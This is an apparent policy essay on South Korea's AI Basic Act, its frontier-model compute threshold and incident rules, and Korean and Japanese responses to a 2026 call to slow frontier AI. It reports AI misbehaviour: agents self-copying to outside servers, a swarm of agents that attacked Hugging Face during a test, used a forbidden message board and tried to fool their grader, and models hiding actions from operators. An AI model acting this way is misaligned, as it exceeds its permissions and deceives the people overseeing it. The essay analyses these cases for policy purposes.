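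In South Korea, a company that offers generative AI must tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI and must label its output. The rules are strictest for deepfakes. According to Eichen in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, an AI-made video that could pass for real must show a logo throughout. Park points out that the duty doesn't bind private users, who make most deepfakes.

High-impact AI means systems that could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights and that are used in an area listed in the law. CSET's English translation of the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) lists energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear materials, hiring and loans, transport, public services, student assessment, and the use of biometric data in criminal investigations. Companies must manage the risks of such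 a system, explain its results as far as technically possible, protect users, have people supervise it and keep records.

The ministry's guidelines narrow this category greatly. A system usually falls outside it if a person with real authority reviews the AI's output and makes the final decision. The ministry expects few current systems to qualify apart from self-driving cars that need no human driver under set conditions. It describes the rules as aimed at future risks.

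The guidelines also affect whom the Act protects. Suppose a developer sells a program for screening job applicants, and a hiring company uses it to reject someone unfairly. Park explains that the ministry counts the hiring company as the "user" whom the developer must protect, while the rejected applicant is only an "affected person". Most of the duties on high-impact AI don't extend to affected persons.

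Some of these rules would help against loss of control. Under the guidelines, developers of high-impact AI should build in emergency stops and error detection, which would be very useful if an AI system running a power grid stopped responding to its operators' commands. But whether an AI system counts as high-impact depends on where a company uses it. A general chatbot that can guide a novice through growing a virus does not count, and neither does an agent that improves its own code inside a laboratory. Naver built its 2026 safety framework around the same category, so the framework leaves out these systems too.

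### The duties for the largest models

Article 32 of the Act deals with frontier AI. A system comes under it only if it meets all three of these conditions in the Act's enforcement decree:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it
- it uses state-of-the-art technology
- its risks could have broad and serious effects on life, safety or basic rights

The developer must then find, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. According to Eichen, the ministry's guidelines expect staff to look for possible misuse, security flaws and other dangers by studying research and past accidents and by attacking the model themselves. They should update the assessment every three months. The assessors must be independent of the teams that develop and sell the model, and they should repeat the assessment after each remedy to see whether it worked.

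The guidelines count a major loss of control as a safety incident. If an AI agent copied itself to an outside server, for example, the developer would have 24 hours after discovering this to tell the ministry. A report on its initial response would be due within seven days and one on the resolution within 15 days. The developer has three months to submit its safety documents after determining that a model meets the conditions, and one month to update them if it finds new risks.

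These duties go further than the Seoul commitments because the developer must report to a government that can order it to correct a violation or suspend the activity. The Seoul commitments are stricter about releasing models, since signatories promised not to release one if they could not bring its risk below a threshold. Article 32 requires a developer to reduce risks but sets no level at which it must withhold the model. The detailed guidelines are also the ministry's interpretation, not binding law.

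The maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), a fiftieth of the maximum under California's law on frontier developers. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reports that the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines. The grace period therefore lasts until at least 22 January 2027. Until it ends, the ministry will investigate only exceptional cases, such as deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation. A suspension order is a bigger threat than a fine, because a developer could lose its Korean customers.

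### How far Korean models are from the line

LG AI Research's technical report on the first K-EXAONE gives 23 billion active parameters and 11 trillion fragments of training text. The usual estimate of its training compute is therefore:

6 × 23 billion × 11 trillion ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations

The table compares this with two American models. Their figures are estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which Park cites and calls speculative.

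| Model | Developer | Estimated training compute | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE | LG AI Research | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | One sixty-sixth |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 times |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 times |

K-EXAONE would still be below the threshold if the estimate of its training compute were off by a factor of two or three. To reach the threshold, LG would need to train a model with about eight times as many active parameters on about eight times as much text. If LG's training compute quadrupled every year, that would take about three years, until early 2029.

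Upstage's newer Solar Open2 is almost certainly below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations too. Even if all of its 250 billion parameters were active for every fragment of text, Upstage would have had to train it on 67 trillion fragments to reach the threshold, six times as many as LG used.

If LG reached the frontier mostly through better methods, the law might not count its model as a frontier model. The European Union's comparable threshold for general-purpose models is 10²⁵ operations. K-EXAONE is below that too, but only by a factor of about seven, and at the same rate of growth LG would cross it in mid-2027. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the ministry deliberately wrote its rules to cover as few companies as possible.

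In September 2025, when the ministry was drafting the decree, The Asia Business Daily reported that no model met the compute standard. Park, writing after the Act took effect, agrees that no Korean model meets it but thinks a few American ones exceed it. GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 already existed in September 2025, so the two accounts conflict unless the ministry rejected outside estimates of those models' compute. American developers have built more capable models since then, and OpenAI and xAI are the companies most likely to be covered now. Each developer has to determine whether its own models meet all three conditions.

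Under the guidelines, a Korean company could also take on these duties by substantially changing somebody else's model, for example by retraining at least a third of its parameters or building it into a high-impact system. A hospital supplier that put a large American model in charge of treatment decisions might have to write the risk assessments itself. Korean companies that buy in their AI could come under the frontier rules sooner this way than by training their own model with 10²⁶ operations.

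### Amendments in 2026

Parliament passed the first substantial amendment before the Act took effect. According to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), part of the amendment came into force with the Act on 22 January and the rest on 21 July. The July part was about wider use of AI. MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) lists priority for certain AI products in public procurement, help for people who have difficulty using AI, and support for start-ups.

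More demanding proposals followed. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counts nine bills between 22 June and 3 August. Two of them bear on severe risk:

- Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party proposed letting the state designate and manage high-risk models that could endanger national security or public safety.
- Kim Hyun of the ruling Democratic Party proposed that businesses set limits on an AI agent's authority in advance and manage the dangers of connecting it to outside systems.

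Kim Sung-won's bill would be the more important change, because the state could act on a model's danger even if the model is below a given size. Kim Hyun's bill is more relevant to the everyday agents that Korean companies already sell. Other bills would exempt minor edits, such as colour correction, from the labelling rules, or extend the high-impact category to AI that assigns work to employees. In early August, seven of the nine bills were before the science committee and two were still open for public comment.

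*과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* (이, 2026) reported in October that an amendment had passed requiring anyone who builds AI training data through government projects to share it on a public platform. On 6 November the president's AI strategy council decided that ministries should generally amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). The exception is defence and security, for which the government plans a separate law.

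The adopted changes concern wider use of AI and the supply of data for it. None lowers the threshold or adds a duty to withhold a dangerous model.

### What companies said about cost and competition

According to Park, Naver and Kakao welcomed the Act's support for industry but worried about its rules. Both build AI services for tens of millions of people in Korea, so they have to add labels and classify systems, and both want help competing with American companies.

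The Korea Internet Corporations Association, which represents internet businesses, was blunter: its research institute published a paper called "Promotion Laws That Block Industry" five days after parliament passed the Act, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*. The association's chairman, Park Seong-ho, spoke at a parliamentary hearing in February 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* reports that industry representatives there wanted a grace period of two to three years and objected to the provisions on high-impact AI, watermarks and official investigations.

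That April, a member of parliament proposed delaying enforcement by three years. The bill failed, but the ministry later granted the one-year grace period for fines and limited its investigations. Industry got part of what it had asked for, although the ministry had its own reasons to be lenient, since other governments were also loosening their AI rules.

Small companies had the most convincing complaint, which was that they had too few people to deal with the rules. Two weeks before the Act took effect, The Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of the World's First AI Framework Act* reported a survey of 101 AI companies in which only 2 percent had prepared for it. The same newspaper's *Does This Qualify as High-Impact AI?* describes a start-up employee who handled policy alone and could do almost nothing else because he faced 420 pages of rules and guidelines. He thought his company was lucky, because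 others had nobody for the job. Six months after the Act took effect, businesses were still asking how to tell whether a system was high-impact, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).

Unclear rules can do harm without making anyone safer. A start-up that can't tell whether its loan software counts as high-impact may drop a useful product, or spend money on lawyers instead of testing. Large companies can more easily afford the cost of compliance, so their complaints are weaker evidence that it is too high.

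American companies lobbied as well. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business, asked the ministry in October 2025 not to make outside certification compulsory and to divide responsibilities more clearly between developers and the businesses that use their systems. Clearer responsibilities would help safety, since each company might otherwise assume that the other had done the testing. But without compulsory certification, developers would be left to judge their own models. The alliance represents many companies, so its request does not show what OpenAI itself thinks about outside tests of its most dangerous models.

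LG and Samsung do not appear by name in these accounts, but little can be inferred from this about their views, because large groups often leave such arguments to associations. LG and Naver also have former executives in government. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister whose ministry set the grace period, previously headed LG AI Research. Ha Jung-woo, who oversaw Naver's AI strategy, is now the full-time vice-chairman of the president's AI strategy council. Both men know how the companies see the Act without a public letter, but their decisions in office are not evidence of what their former employers wanted.

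### Severe risk and Choi Dae-seon's criticism

These objections concern definitions, labels, deadlines and inspections, not whether AI could kill large numbers of people or escape human control. The people who connected the Act with severe risk were mostly officials, politicians and academics. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials described the Act's safety duties for frontier AI as the first of their kind in the world.

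A simple explanation for the difference is that Korean companies have to label their AI's output now, while Article 32 won't apply to their own models for years. A trade association has little reason to spend its time in parliament on a rule that doesn't yet affect its Korean members, so we can infer little about its view of the danger from its silence about loss of control.

Choi Dae-seon, a Soongsil University professor who heads an AI safety research centre, made the most direct criticism at a government seminar in Seoul on 1 October 2026. He argued that neither the high-impact category nor the compute-based one can adequately manage frontier AI, because these systems are rapidly becoming more general and less predictable (서, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"*). He called for technical and legal remedies.

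Choi's point about generality is persuasive. The high-impact category works for a system with one job, such as approving loans. But a frontier model can both write a loan assessment and look for flaws in a water company's software, and nobody can list all its uses before release.

The compute threshold avoids that problem, but it doesn't count improvements made after training, such as those made by Sakana AI's self-improving coding agent. It also misses small models that are dangerous in a single field.

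The other two conditions do not correct these errors. Because a system has to meet all three, they can exempt a large but harmless model from the duties but can't bring in a small, dangerous one. If the ministry could also add any model that failed a safety test, such as one for whether it helps people make biological weapons, the threshold would become a way to choose which models to examine first instead of a limit on which ones the duties apply to.

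The threshold is easy to calculate in advance, so a start-up with a small model knows at once that it has no frontier duties. Tests for dangerous abilities take longer, and experts disagree about what the results mean. Choi's criticism supports adding to the threshold more than abolishing it.

Ha spoke at the same seminar but did not answer Choi in the reported remarks. He said that there were many different concerns and that Korea had no choice but to acquire safe frontier AI of its own. The council's decision in November to work through amendments leaves room for the change Choi wants, and Kim Sung-won's bill would partly achieve it, but neither is a direct reply from the government.

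### Japan's law of 2025

Japan chose a much lighter approach. Its Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology became law on 4 June 2025. The purpose clause describes AI as a fundamental technology for developing the country's economy and society (Japanese Law Translation, 2025). The law's 28 articles cover general principles, basic measures, a national AI plan and a government headquarters for AI strategy, with no chapter on penalties.

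Japan's law gives businesses vague duties. Companies that develop or use AI should try to make good use of it, and they must cooperate with government measures. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give advice and guidance. The law's principles mention crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement as possible results of improper use. The law has no equivalent of Korea's compute threshold, high-impact category or 24-hour deadline.

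If a Japanese company trained a model as large as Grok 4 and found that it sometimes hid its actions from its operators, this law would not require the company to report the problem unless the government asked about it. Officials could advise the company to delay the release, but the law would not let them fine it for going ahead. They would have to rely on persuasion, other laws and the company's own caution. Persuasion can work in Japan, where large companies value good relations with ministries, but it is a weak safeguard against a company determined to be first.

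Japanese companies' reaction to the law is harder to establish than the Korean reaction, but two companies have taken positions that bear on it. The law contains none of the enforceable limits that NTT requested with Yomiuri in 2024. It fits much better with Son's advice to President Lee to move beyond regulating AI. Neither statement was a response to the law.

### Which risks the laws give executives a reason to discuss

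Korea's Act gives the heads of companies like Naver and Kakao practical reasons to talk about labels, deepfakes, explanations and mistakes in sensitive areas such as health care. Staff have to classify products, and the ministry can ask for their records. Korean companies will therefore probably say more about AI safety, mostly about these subjects.

Korea's AI law gives the largest American developers a legal reason to discuss misuse and loss of control with officials in Seoul. LG executives will have the same reason only if the company trains a far larger model or builds a foreign one into a high-impact system, or if parliament changes the law. Fines are at most $20,000, so even a covered company will probably care more about its reputation and its access to Korean customers than about the penalty.

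Japan's law gives executives reasons to discuss investment, adoption and cooperation with the government. It also gives them some reason to mention crime, privacy and copyright, since officials may investigate harm to people's rights. It gives them no particular reason to discuss mass death or losing control of AI.

Legal compliance therefore rarely explains why a Korean or Japanese executive warns about loss of control. Such a warning may still serve a commercial or political purpose, but it is better evidence of personal concern than a paragraph about watermarks, which the company would have needed for legal reasons anyway.

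## Industrial policy and the 2026 call to slow AI development

South Korea's government wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers, and it supplies computing power to companies that build models for it. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower progress at the frontier, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed. Korea's science minister said in response that Korea could not risk slowing down, and the head of Upstage wanted Korea to acquire self-improving AI first. They had a good case against Korea slowing down alone, but Amodei had proposed that the leading companies slow down together.

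### The national model contest

Korean officials want home-grown models partly because they fear losing access to foreign ones. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said in July 2026 that states would increasingly control frontier models almost like nuclear weapons. He asked whether people could keep using a foreign AI service if it suddenly stopped or its price rose 20 or 100 times (서, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "독자 AI 확보 못하면 글로벌 기업에 종속*). The nuclear comparison could also support a policy of not building such models, since most countries, including Korea, have agreed not to build nuclear weapons and to let inspectors check compliance.

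The government's main policy tool is the contest to produce a national model. The government chose five teams for the first stage, and Kakao was not among them. The table is based on Lee's Korea Times report.

| Team leader | Result |
|---|---|
| LG AI Research | In the final stage |
| SK Telecom | In the final stage |
| Upstage | In the final stage |
| Naver Cloud | Eliminated in January 2026 |
| NC AI | Eliminated in January 2026 |
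| Motif Technologies | Joined after January, eliminated in August 2026 |

Two of the three remaining teams will win. The decision is expected in early 2027 according to *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정* (박, 2026), or at the end of 2026 according to *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SK텔레콤·업스테이지 ‘통과’…모티프 ‘탈락’* (헤럴드경제 미주판, 2026).

The finalists get more computing power. The ministry planned to provide about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 processors in the second half of 2026, up from about 768 in the first half. That is far fewer than the 27,500 newer chips that Noetra plans to use in Japan. The processors probably matter more to a start-up like Upstage than to the LG group. The teams also become known as representing the country, which should help them sell to ministries and cautious businesses.

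안 (2026) reports in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"* that the ministry is discussing a new kind of support for top-tier models, which may be larger than what the contest offers. Bae wants to develop frontier models alongside the contest. In July he had not settled the budget or the method and was still trying to persuade the rest of the government. Companies already out of the contest therefore also have a reason to stay on good terms with the ministry.

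### How much safety counts in the contest

*독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) gives the scores from the August evaluation. The averages are for all four teams.

| Part of the evaluation | Points available | Average | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 9.48 | 11.9 (Motif) |
| Korean benchmark | 15 | 13.05 | 13.4 (SK Telecom) |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | 28.75 | 29.5 (LG) |
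| 49 heads of AI start-ups | 15 | 10.53 | 11.6 (SK Telecom) |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.03 | 7.6 (LG) |

Safety was one of seven fields in the Korean benchmark, along with mathematics, knowledge, long documents, reliability, Korean and following instructions. If the fields shared the benchmark's 15 points equally, safety was worth about 2.1 of the 100 total points. It can hardly have helped any team win, because the best team scored only 0.35 points above the average on all seven fields combined.

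The experts awarded points for strategy and technology, results and plans, and wider effects on the economy. They may also have given some credit for safety, since the ministry praised LG's risk management. Motif had the most capable model but lost, which the ministry attributed to weaker usability. A team that wants to win therefore has much more reason to get its model into a web portal or a factory than to find out whether the model would resist its operators.

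The ministry could easily change this, since as of August it had not yet set the scoring for the final stage. Five points for an outside test of dangerous abilities would exceed the four-point gap between the best and worst teams on all the August benchmarks.

### From the companies into government

Bae led LG AI Research before he became minister in 2025 and was still in office in mid-September 2026. Ha Jung-woo, who led Naver's Future AI Center, gave his first press conference as full-time vice-chairman of the National AI Strategy Committee on 31 August 2026. He was still in that post on 26 October, when he told a forum in parliament that the success of Korea's move to AI would depend on regional industries (조, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 “AI 대전환 성패는 지역이 좌우”*).

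Naver's 2024 safety framework made a sharp rise in capability a reason to test a model, and gave Ha's old centre a part in discussing risks. As vice-chairman, Ha mostly treats capability as something Korea lacks. He told reporters that export controls would become more likely as models such as Anthropic's Mythos got better at hacking, so Korea had to be able to build competitive AI itself (최 and 안, 2026, *하정우 "프론티어 AI, 우리 스스로 만들어야⋯독파모 방식도 재검토"*). A week later he said that only the United States and China could leave AI competition to private companies, and that everywhere else government and business had to work as "one team". He called the years to 2030 a "golden time" and wanted Korea to export intelligence instead of merely renting out data centres (안, 2026, *하정우 "2030년까지 AI 골든타임…정책 연속성·실행력 중요*).

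Ha's emphasis has changed, but that is weak evidence that he changed his mind. The framework was a company document, and it doesn't show how much he wrote or believed. His new job is to coordinate ministries that want a stronger AI industry. Naver was also promoting sovereign AI while he worked there, so that part of his message isn't new.

The contrast is even weaker for Bae. He had already left LG when it published in 2026 its long list of risks, including AGI built without safety work, so the list is not evidence of his views. His former laboratory and his ministry also both want a Korean frontier model.

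Bae's ministry also runs a contest in which his former employer, LG, is competing. LG came first with both the outside experts and the public, and there is no sign that Bae influenced either group. Ha's former employer was out of the contest by January. Their former jobs are more likely to influence them in a subtler way, because people who spent years trying to catch up with American laboratories bring that aim into government.

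### Amodei's proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that recursive self-improvement had begun and could advance too fast for humans to control. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, although nobody had asked them to.

*이대론 인류멸종" VS "中 감속할까"…빅테크 덮친 'AI 속도조절' 딜레마* (오 and 윤, 2026) draws on an investigation by METR to report that about 700 agents took part in that attack during a test of their cybersecurity skills. The agents shared information on a message board they had no permission to use and looked for ways to fool the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over much of the internet.

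His plan has three steps, which companies and governments can take in any order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety work and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
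3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and find ways to verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would take it too. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. He was not asking anyone to stop training models.

Lee Seong-yeop, a Korea University professor, writes in 전자신문's *AI 속도조절의 필요성과 실현가능성* (2026) that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed or doubted a coordinated slowdown. Critics also questioned the supporters' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow. 권 (2026), in *앞에선 AI속도조절 한목소리…뒤에선 'IPO·주도권' 복잡한 셈법*, adds that a pause would save leading companies huge computing costs while they kept selling their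 existing models. Rules written by those companies could also keep newcomers out.

Such rules might keep out newcomers like Upstage and LG, so Koreans have some reason for suspicion. But the attack on Hugging Face happened, regardless of what Amodei hopes to gain. The idea was also not his alone. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI research. They wrote that each company and country was under pressure "not to unilaterally slow" down, and they asked only for the tools to make a joint slowdown possible, not for the slowdown itself.

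### "Speed responsibility"

Bae replied on social media on 16 September. He wrote that Korea had no room to slow down and that AI needed "speed responsibility" instead of speed control, meaning that it should be developed and used quickly while safeguards are strengthened at the same pace. He argued that moderating speed was different for a country in the lead than for one still catching up, according to 안 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "AI에 필요한 건 '속도조절'이 아니라 '속도책임'"*. 박 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지*, quotes him as wanting a bold foot on the accelerator and a brake that worked.

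Korean companies and academics had proposed something similar the day before. *AI 감속론에 복잡해진 한국 전략…속도조절도 '차등 적용'* (김, 2026) found that they preferred stronger product safeguards to slower research, because competitors such as China would carry on. 김's follow-up article, *"200㎞ 달려도 도로에선 100㎞"…한국 AI, 어디서 브레이크 걸까* (2026), compared this approach to a car that can do 200 kilometres an hour but keeps to 100 on the road. Research would continue at full speed, and limits would apply once a model reached the market and started to act on people's behalf.

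A limit that begins at release is a sensible way to deal with most harm to customers, since a bank's AI agent can't empty anyone's account while it is still in the laboratory. But it would not have prevented the attack that alarmed Amodei, which came from unreleased models during a test. Laboratories also need to limit how fast they develop models, or at least contain them securely.

Bae's brake is also hard to find in the AI Basic Act, which sets no level of risk at which a developer must stop.

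### The seminar of 1 October

The National AI Strategy Committee held a seminar in Seoul on 1 October to decide how Korea should respond to the calls for a slowdown. About 70 people from ministries, research institutes and the committee attended. 김 (2026) reports in *국가AI전략위, AI 개발 속도 논의…'속도 책임론' 강조* that the committee adopted Bae's idea of "speed responsibility", which holds that Korea should keep closing the gap with foreign companies while acquiring the means to assess and control its models.

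Ha accepted that AI had become more dangerous as it improved, but he thought it was more important to find a way for Korea to become a leading country with strong abilities, according to 박 (2026), in *국가AI전략위 “AI 속도조절 없다”…역량 키우며 검증·통제 강화 제안*. He called safe frontier AI essential for joining the top three and making Korea an irreplaceable part of the world's AI supply chain. His committee would coordinate ministries to balance catching up with security.

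Kim Sung-hoon, Upstage's chief executive, went further. He said AI was moving beyond superintelligence to an age in which it evolves by itself. He warned that if Korea slowed down, its gap with the big foreign companies could become permanent and its dependence on them could deepen. 서 reports that Kim wanted Korea to acquire self-evolving technology first and only then consider slowing down, with safeguards in line with the global trend. 김 reports that he recommended preparing safeguards while acquiring the technology. 김's version is considerably safer, but it paraphrases Kim, while 서 quotes him directly.

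Self-improvement is the first of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down, so by 서's account Kim would postpone the slowdown until the danger it is meant to address had already begun. That might leave little time. Suppose the first self-improved generation of a model takes 12 months to develop, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. All the later generations together would then take 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months, so a government that began discussing safeguards only after the first generation would have a year to deal with all the rest. Real progress may be much slower, as it was in Sakana's small experiments, but Kim himself expects a major change.

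Kim has a point about knowledge, since Koreans who have never built a self-improving system will find it harder to judge whether someone else's is safe. Lee Han-ul, vice-president of the AI security company AIM Intelligence, argued at the seminar that Korea needed to be able to evaluate and control models independently, and to cooperate with other countries. But researchers can learn a lot from small, isolated systems, and they don't need to reach the frontier of self-improvement before agreeing on a limit.

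The committee proposed speeding up verification and control instead of slowing development. Korea has a long way to go, since according to a ZDNet Korea headline three days earlier, the country had only six safety-evaluation staff. More evaluators would be useful at any pace of development, and they could serve other countries too. But a test protects people only if somebody must act on the result. If evaluators found that a model hides its mistakes from its developers, and the developers needed six months to discover why, faster verification would reveal the problem sooner, but somebody would still have to slow development for those six months. Choi Dae-seon complained at the same seminar that Korea's legal categories don't fit frontier AI, which makes it doubtful that anyone would be obliged to do so.

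### The larger companies and Japan

Neither 김 nor 서 mentions a seminar speaker from Naver, LG, Kakao, SK or Samsung. This shows little about what those companies think, because the organisers chose the speakers.

Five days later, Naver Cloud executive Bae Seong-jun addressed the policy behind the dispute at a forum in Seoul, although he was not replying to Amodei. He said that hardly any country could supply every layer of AI from its own technology and capital. 최 (2026), in *"컴퓨팅 주권은 소유 아닌 의사결정권"⋯네이버클라우드, 'AI 운영 주권' 개념 제시*, reports that he defined sovereignty as the power to decide how a system is built, run and changed. Under this definition, Koreans could use foreign chips and even foreign models, as long as they controlled where the data was, what security rules applied and who could alter the service.

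This definition suits Naver, which left the national contest because of its use of Chinese components and sells the cloud services that Bae Seong-jun wants the government to buy. Still, his version of sovereign AI is one Korea could achieve without winning a race to the frontier. It addresses only part of the minister's worry, because a foreign company could still refuse to supply its next model. To protect itself against that, Korea would need a good open-weight model or one of its own, but the model would not have to improve itself.

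In Japan, Sakana AI takes a position close to Kim's, arguing that AI self-improvement is a way for smaller countries to compete. Son also opposes a slowdown, but he can't argue that he is behind, because SoftBank has so much money in OpenAI.

Japan's industrial policy has a similar direction to Korea's, but it is less exposed to a dispute about frontier models because models for robots, such as Noetra's, compete in a separate field. A slowdown that applied only to the most capable general models might affect Noetra very little, though it could harm SoftBank a great deal.

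### Whether a country that is behind should slow down alone

The case against slowing down unilaterally is strong. If LG, SK Telecom and Upstage stopped work tomorrow, the leading American and Chinese AI companies would reach each new level of capability at about the same time as they would otherwise. Korea would lose money and independence, and the world would be hardly any safer.

The argument is much weaker as a reply to Amodei, because his first step involves no slowdown and his second and third would be taken jointly. A Korean company could let in outside evaluators now, as Anthropic has promised to do. It would give up some secrecy and use some staff time, but it would not have to delay any model. Bae and Kim explained why Korea shouldn't slow down on its own, but left open what it should do if the leaders slowed down together.

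The effect of a joint slowdown on Korea would depend on the kind of limit. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers create AI above a specified level of capability. Korean developers' models are well below the frontier, so they could accept such a limit today and keep working at full speed, catching up while the leaders waited.

A limit on the rate of progress is less attractive because, if everyone had to improve at the same reduced speed, the countries would stay in the same order and Kim's fear of a permanent gap would be reasonable. Amodei's second step mentions limits on the rate of progress, and he promises that coordination would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". A Korean minister can fairly object to that, and could ask for a limit on capability instead, or for guaranteed access to the leaders' models in return for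 accepting a slower pace.

The argument from being behind also has an expiry date. Suppose a Korean developer is g months behind the leaders and normally progresses as fast as they do. The leaders then slow to a fraction f of their usual speed, while the Korean developer carries on as before. It draws level after

T = g / (1 − f)

months. If it starts 12 months behind and the leaders halve their speed, it catches up after 24 months. That is roughly as long as the extra time Amodei hopes for. From then on, a Korean decision to continue would matter as much as an American one, and the developer might arrive with fewer safety staff and less experience of dangerous models. The more successful the industrial policy is, the sooner its best excuse for not slowing down runs out.

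Other followers can make the same argument. France, Japan and Korea may each be right that their own effect is small, but if they all go ahead, the leaders will see several competitors closing in and may abandon a slowdown they would otherwise have kept. Korea could avoid this by promising to observe a capability limit once the main American and Chinese developers do, subject to inspection. Korea would give up nothing if the others refused. Experts quoted by 오 and 윤 want an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a middle-sized country with good evaluators would be a natural member.

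Korea also has more influence over AI development than its own models give it. Samsung and SK hynix make most of the fast memory that advanced AI processors need, so a joint slowdown would be easier to enforce with Korean help. It would also hurt Korea, because slower development could mean fewer chip orders. On 14 September the main Korean share index fell by more than 3 percent, although 오 and 윤 note that tension in the Middle East may have contributed. Apart from being behind in AI, Korea therefore has an economic reason to resist even a joint slowdown.

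### Other explanations for the companies' caution

Korean technology companies have rarely named a danger that would make them stop developing AI, and the one model developer who spoke at the seminar wanted to develop it faster. Industrial policy may be one reason, but there could be others.

Industrial policy explains the form of the argument well. Kim's warning about a permanent gap came two weeks after Bae's post, when his company was hoping to become one of two national champions. It would be awkward for a finalist to tell the ministry that the goal of the contest is dangerous. But the policy can't explain everything. LG listed self-replication and AGI among its risks while it was competing, and Naver dropped loss of control from its framework in July 2026, six months after leaving the contest. If fear of the ministry were the main cause, Naver should have become more outspoken than LG.

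These companies haven't set thresholds for stopping because they are behind the frontier. Being behind doesn't explain why Kim talks openly about self-evolving AI and wants to build it, or why Naver wrote more about loss of control in 2024 than in 2026, since Naver trailed the leaders in both years.

Commercial interest fits more of the cases. 서울신문's *AI 속도조절론 ‘세기의 논쟁’… 엔비디아 “가속” MS “통제* (2026) describes the American companies as dividing along the same lines, with the chipmaker Nvidia in favour of acceleration and Anthropic and OpenAI in favour of safety checks and a slower pace. Companies that are behind, or that sell chips, lose more from a slowdown than companies in the lead. The explanation also covers SoftBank, which has no part in the Korean contest. But it can be made to fit almost anyone. 박정민 (2026) notes in *"통제불능 우려"…AI 빅테크 수장들 '속도조절' 한목소리* that the American leaders had opposed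 heavy regulation at a G20 meeting only ten days before Amodei's essay. Their commercial position can't have changed much in that time.

Press coverage may explain some of the apparent silence. 최 and 안 published eight questions and answers from Ha's first press conference, five days after METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The questions were about export controls, the contest, budgets, data and the division of work in government, and none was about losing control of AI. Coverage can't explain the silence at the seminar, though, because the slowdown was its subject and the speakers chose what to say.

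Commercial interest and distance probably explain most of what these leaders say about extreme risk, and industrial policy strengthens both. It pays companies to catch up and lets them describe catching up as a duty to the country. The ministry could help separate these causes in the final stage of the contest by making outside tests for dangerous behaviour a condition of its computing support. A company that objected could then no longer say that it was only following national policy.
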